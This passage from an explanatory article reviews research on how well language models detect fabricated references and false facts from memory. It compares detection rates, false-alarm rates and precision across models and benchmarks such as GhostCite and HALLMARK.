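Invalid references are far rarer in published papers. Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million references from eight conferences and confirmed 739 as invalid, about one in 3,000. They treat this as a minimum because their program checked only titles. At that rate, the check would raise more than 400 flags for each invalid reference it caught. A check that helps with a chatbot's reading list could therefore be useless for screening published work in general.

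### Recognising a fact before recalling it

The detection and false alarm rates depend on what the model has learned. To study how that learning develops, Davidson and colleagues trained models on 150 invented facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease." Because the facts were new, the researchers knew exactly how often each model had seen them.

Eight open models from four families were trained on ten differently worded sentences per fact, with no questions in the training data. After each pass through the sentences, each model was asked to produce the answer ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and to judge a proposed one. It was asked both whether the proposed answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a habit of saying yes wouldn't be mistaken for knowledge.

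In every model family, the ability to judge an answer developed before the ability to produce it. This gives three regimes:

1. With very little exposure to a fact, the model can neither recall nor recognise it.
2. With more exposure, it can recognise the right answer but often can't produce it.
3. With enough exposure, it can do both.

A self-check can help most in the second regime. In the first, the model has no knowledge to check an invented answer against, and in the third, its answers rarely need checking.

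After the models trained further on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy. A model may therefore recognise a title it can no longer recall.

This robustness has a drawback when facts change. The researchers trained the models again on sentences rewritten to give each fact a new answer. The models then produced the new answer, but when asked to judge, they confirmed both it and the old one. The new sentences didn't state that the old answer was wrong, and real news often doesn't either. A fresh-context check could therefore pass an outdated claim that the model would no longer make unprompted.

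### GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3

Developers don't disclose how often a fact appeared in a commercial model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues used three kinds of record from 2002 to 2024 that receive different amounts of coverage. Closing values of the S&P 500 share index get the most, basketball scores get less, and winning lottery numbers get very little. For each record, the model had to produce the value, judge the true value and judge a slightly altered one. The results below are averages over the three kinds of record, with the models set to reason briefly.

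| Model | Produces the true value | Accepts the true value | Rejects the false value | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% |

The models passed through the regimes in the same order as in the training experiments. They recalled and recognised recent share prices well, while older or less widely reported records more often fell into the first two regimes. Lottery numbers never fully reached the third regime.

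GPT-5.4 produced the right score for basketball games from around 2013 50% of the time, but when shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask GPT-5.4 to judge each version separately. If the two verdicts are independent, it will accept only the right version 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise, it will accept both or neither, leaving the dispute unsettled.

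More reasoning didn't fix weak recall, and it made the OpenAI models more inclined to accept the values they were shown, true or false. With reasoning set to medium rather than low, GPT-5.4 mini accepted more true values (91%, up from 71%) but rejected fewer false ones (43%, down from 54%). The Gemini models changed less, except for the smallest, which accepted fewer true values and rejected more false ones.

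When a model has no memory of a record, its verdict may depend on a guess about the test. Given lottery numbers from 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that it had no database to consult and that statements in such prompts are often accurate, so it should accept the numbers. In another case, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably a fabricated test, again without using any information about the draw.

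Models also showed traces of old answers alongside new ones. The researchers asked them which song held a certain position in the Billboard Hot 100, an American music chart, in a given week. The models were less likely to reject a song that had held that position a week earlier or later than to reject a random song from the top ten.

These results don't carry over directly to self-checks, because the researchers planted the false values. Earlier work found no gap between producing and judging answers on a benchmark of common factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those facts were so well covered that the models had already reached the third regime.

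### Can a score be worse than chance?

Xu and colleagues also gave their 13 models 100 references from published papers, 50 valid and 50 invalid, and asked them to judge each one true or false. The models averaged 38%, and only one scored above 50%.

| Model | Valid references accepted | Invalid references rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 8 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 36% |
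| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 27% |

The researchers conclude that models can't reliably check references, but that alone doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 scored so far below chance. A model that couldn't tell valid references from invalid ones would score near 50%, whether it guessed at random or gave the same verdict every time. If all of Claude Sonnet 4's replies were usable verdicts, it accepted 35 invalid references and only 12 valid ones, and reversing its verdicts would give a score of 73%.

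Some of the valid references that the models rejected may have had errors in the authors, year or venue. The prompt told the models to answer "true" only if these details and the title were all accurate, but the program that screened the references compared only titles. A model that rejected a reference because its year was wrong would be marked incorrect if the program had counted that reference as valid. This would not explain why the models accepted invalid references.

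The invalid references could be misleading in another way. One invalid title in the wider collection is an incorrect version of the title of a real paper on a method called AugMix. It appeared in 16 of the papers the researchers examined, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations of it. The researchers traced the error to a citation button on a website that hosts conference papers. A model could have learned the incorrect title from its training data, and a web search would find it too.

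Missing or unreadable replies could also lower both columns if the scoring counted them as errors. The published counts don't distinguish a wrong verdict from no verdict. In the same study's reference-writing task, two of the models often failed to produce readable output. Claude Sonnet 4 always succeeded, however, so missing or unreadable replies are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

It is also unclear whether the models could search the web. The researchers switched on search and step-by-step reasoning through a company that resells access to many models, and they acknowledge that these settings may not have activated the developers' own tools. When the models wrote references with these settings on, the average share of invalid references rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%. We therefore can't tell how much the 38% reflects memory and how much it reflects search.

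### The same task with clearer labels

The models did much better in *HALLMARK*, a larger test by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026). Its 2,526 references include real papers from machine-learning conferences and false references of 14 types. Some false references have a non-working identifier or placeholder authors such as John Doe, while others have a title that differs from the real one by a word or two. The results below are for one part of the benchmark, with 1,119 references. The last column shows the precision these rates would give if 2% of references were false.

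| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 71% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 88% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 60% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 74% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a reference checker | 99% | 43% | 78% | 4% |
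| Reference checker, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 98% | 35% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% in GhostCite but has a balanced accuracy of 71% here, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of references and the scoring. All the models in the first four rows answered from memory and beat chance, but none would beat accepting every reference if only 2% were false.

Access to tools raised the detection rate but also caused more false alarms. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although no database lists every paper. In a separate analysis of three databases, flagging every reference missing from at least one of them gave a false alarm rate of 73%. Flagging only those missing from all three reduced the rate to 5%.

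In the last row, a program checks the reference against databases and passes only unclear cases to Claude, which can then use tools. This setup is no longer a self-check, and Kim and colleagues treat its results as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

The results from memory may be too favourable as well. Most of the false references are altered versions of real ones, and none of the models was checking its own inventions. Nearly all the models caught the easy types, such as placeholder authors, but they had more trouble with swapped authors and slightly altered titles. Of 72 fabricated references from real incidents, 40 were entirely invented but plausible, with no such obvious clue.

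Unfamiliar real papers cause the opposite problem, false alarms. On a set that included real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%, and eight of the 12 models had rates of about 60% or more. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 12%. Their training data is more recent, so they may have seen more of the papers. GhostCite found that references with recent dates are also more likely to be fabricated, which adds to the difficulty.

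The ranking of the models is more stable than the percentages. In a smaller test with four prompts, changing the wording moved a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 points but hardly changed the ranking. Results for the same commercial model could also change over time. Claude Opus 4.7's false alarm rate was 7% in May 2026 and 15% when the test was repeated in September.

### Checking facts from memory

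References are an unusually demanding test because a model has to remember exact names and titles. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) used nine sets of short claims about cities, companies, people and other topics. People wrote some of the claims, and programs or language models produced the rest. The researchers showed three small open models ten worked examples and asked them to reason before giving each claim a score.

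Asking the model explicitly about each claim gave an average AUROC of 0.72. A simpler score that requires no question, the probability the model assigns to the claim's wording, reached 0.69. The question therefore added only a little overall, but it worked better for the least-known subjects, where the wording probabilities failed. It was less suitable for non-English claims, because the models refused or gave similar non-answers to as many as 58% of them.

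The small models reached 0.775 when given five snippets from a web search, while GPT-4.1 reached 0.84 from memory alone. A large model's memory can therefore be more useful than a small model's search results, at least for claims like these. But at 0.84, a true claim still ranks below a false one in about one pair in six, so the scores are better suited to choosing which claims to look up than to accepting or deleting claims automatically.

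A small classifier trained on the models' activations had an average AUROC of 0.733, only slightly better than asking the models. The benefit was larger for Llama 3.1, at 0.777 compared with 0.747.

### Contradictions, fabrications and omissions

Some errors can be found by reading the text, but others only by knowing what should be there. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?*, using explanations of moral judgements about 400 scenarios, each with a picture and a short text. They altered sound explanations by adding a contradiction, inventing a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text, or removing a necessary step. They then gave six models the scenario and the explanation and asked them to identify any error.

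Detection rates ranged from 70% to 94% for contradictions, 50% to 88% for invented details and 30% to 68% for omissions. In a repeat test with 50 explanations of each kind and five attempts at each, the rates were 100%, 95.6% and 28.4%. The five attempts together caught only 42% of the omissions, so repeating the same question wouldn't have found most of them.

People had similar difficulty. Among 800 participants, those who saw a contradiction reported an error 69% of the time, compared with 66% for invented details and 39% for omissions. About 16% reported an error in a sound explanation.

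In this test, the model could compare each detail with the picture and text, so the 95.6% doesn't show how often it would detect invented references.

Asking specifically about omissions helps models find them but can also cause more false alarms. With a general question, the models found 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. A prompt that described the three kinds of error raised detection to 79% with the same false alarm rate. With a prompt aimed only at omissions, the models found 90% but flagged half the sound explanations. The balanced accuracies are about 56%, 80% and 70%, so the second prompt was the best of the three unless missing an omission is much worse than a false alarm.

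A model asked to check a literature review might flag two incompatible dates and a strange title but not mention that the review leaves out the main study on its subject. Asking separately what is missing gives the model a better chance of catching the omission, but any study it then names could be invented.

### When should you expect a check to work?

The prospects depend mainly on whether the model has something to compare the claim with. The following are rough expectations for a capable model without search, based on these experiments:

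| What needs checking | Prospect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An answer about a passage in the prompt | Good | The evidence is in view |
| A well-known paper with an invented venue | Good | The model probably remembers the real venue |
| A well-known paper with one word of its title changed | Uncertain | The model must remember the exact wording |
| A paper that few others mention | Poor | The model may never have learned that it exists |
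| A paper newer than most of the training data | Poor | A real title may look invented |
| A fact that has recently changed | Poor | The model may confirm the old and new versions |
| A missing study or caveat | Poor with a general question | The text contains no wrong statement to notice |

"Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" belongs in the fourth row, so the reader would learn little even from a firm verdict on it. The direct and indirect questions worked well on GPT-4's invented titles, but that task was easier on average because GPT-4 had learned many of the real titles.

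A developer can replace these expectations with measured rates by running the check on claims that the model produced and someone has looked up. The sample needs to be fairly large. With 50 fabrications and 50 true claims, as in GhostCite, a measured detection rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points, and a false alarm rate of 10% has a margin of about 8 points. A flag could then multiply the odds of fabrication by as little as 3 or as much as 40. With 500 of each, the range narrows to roughly 5 to 10.

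The developer also needs to estimate how common fabrications are in actual use, because a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims doesn't provide that rate. Looking up a random sample of the model's references would provide it. If 5% are fabricated and a flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by 5 to 10, between 21% and 34% of flags will be correct. That is enough to justify looking up the flagged references, but not deleting them without checking.
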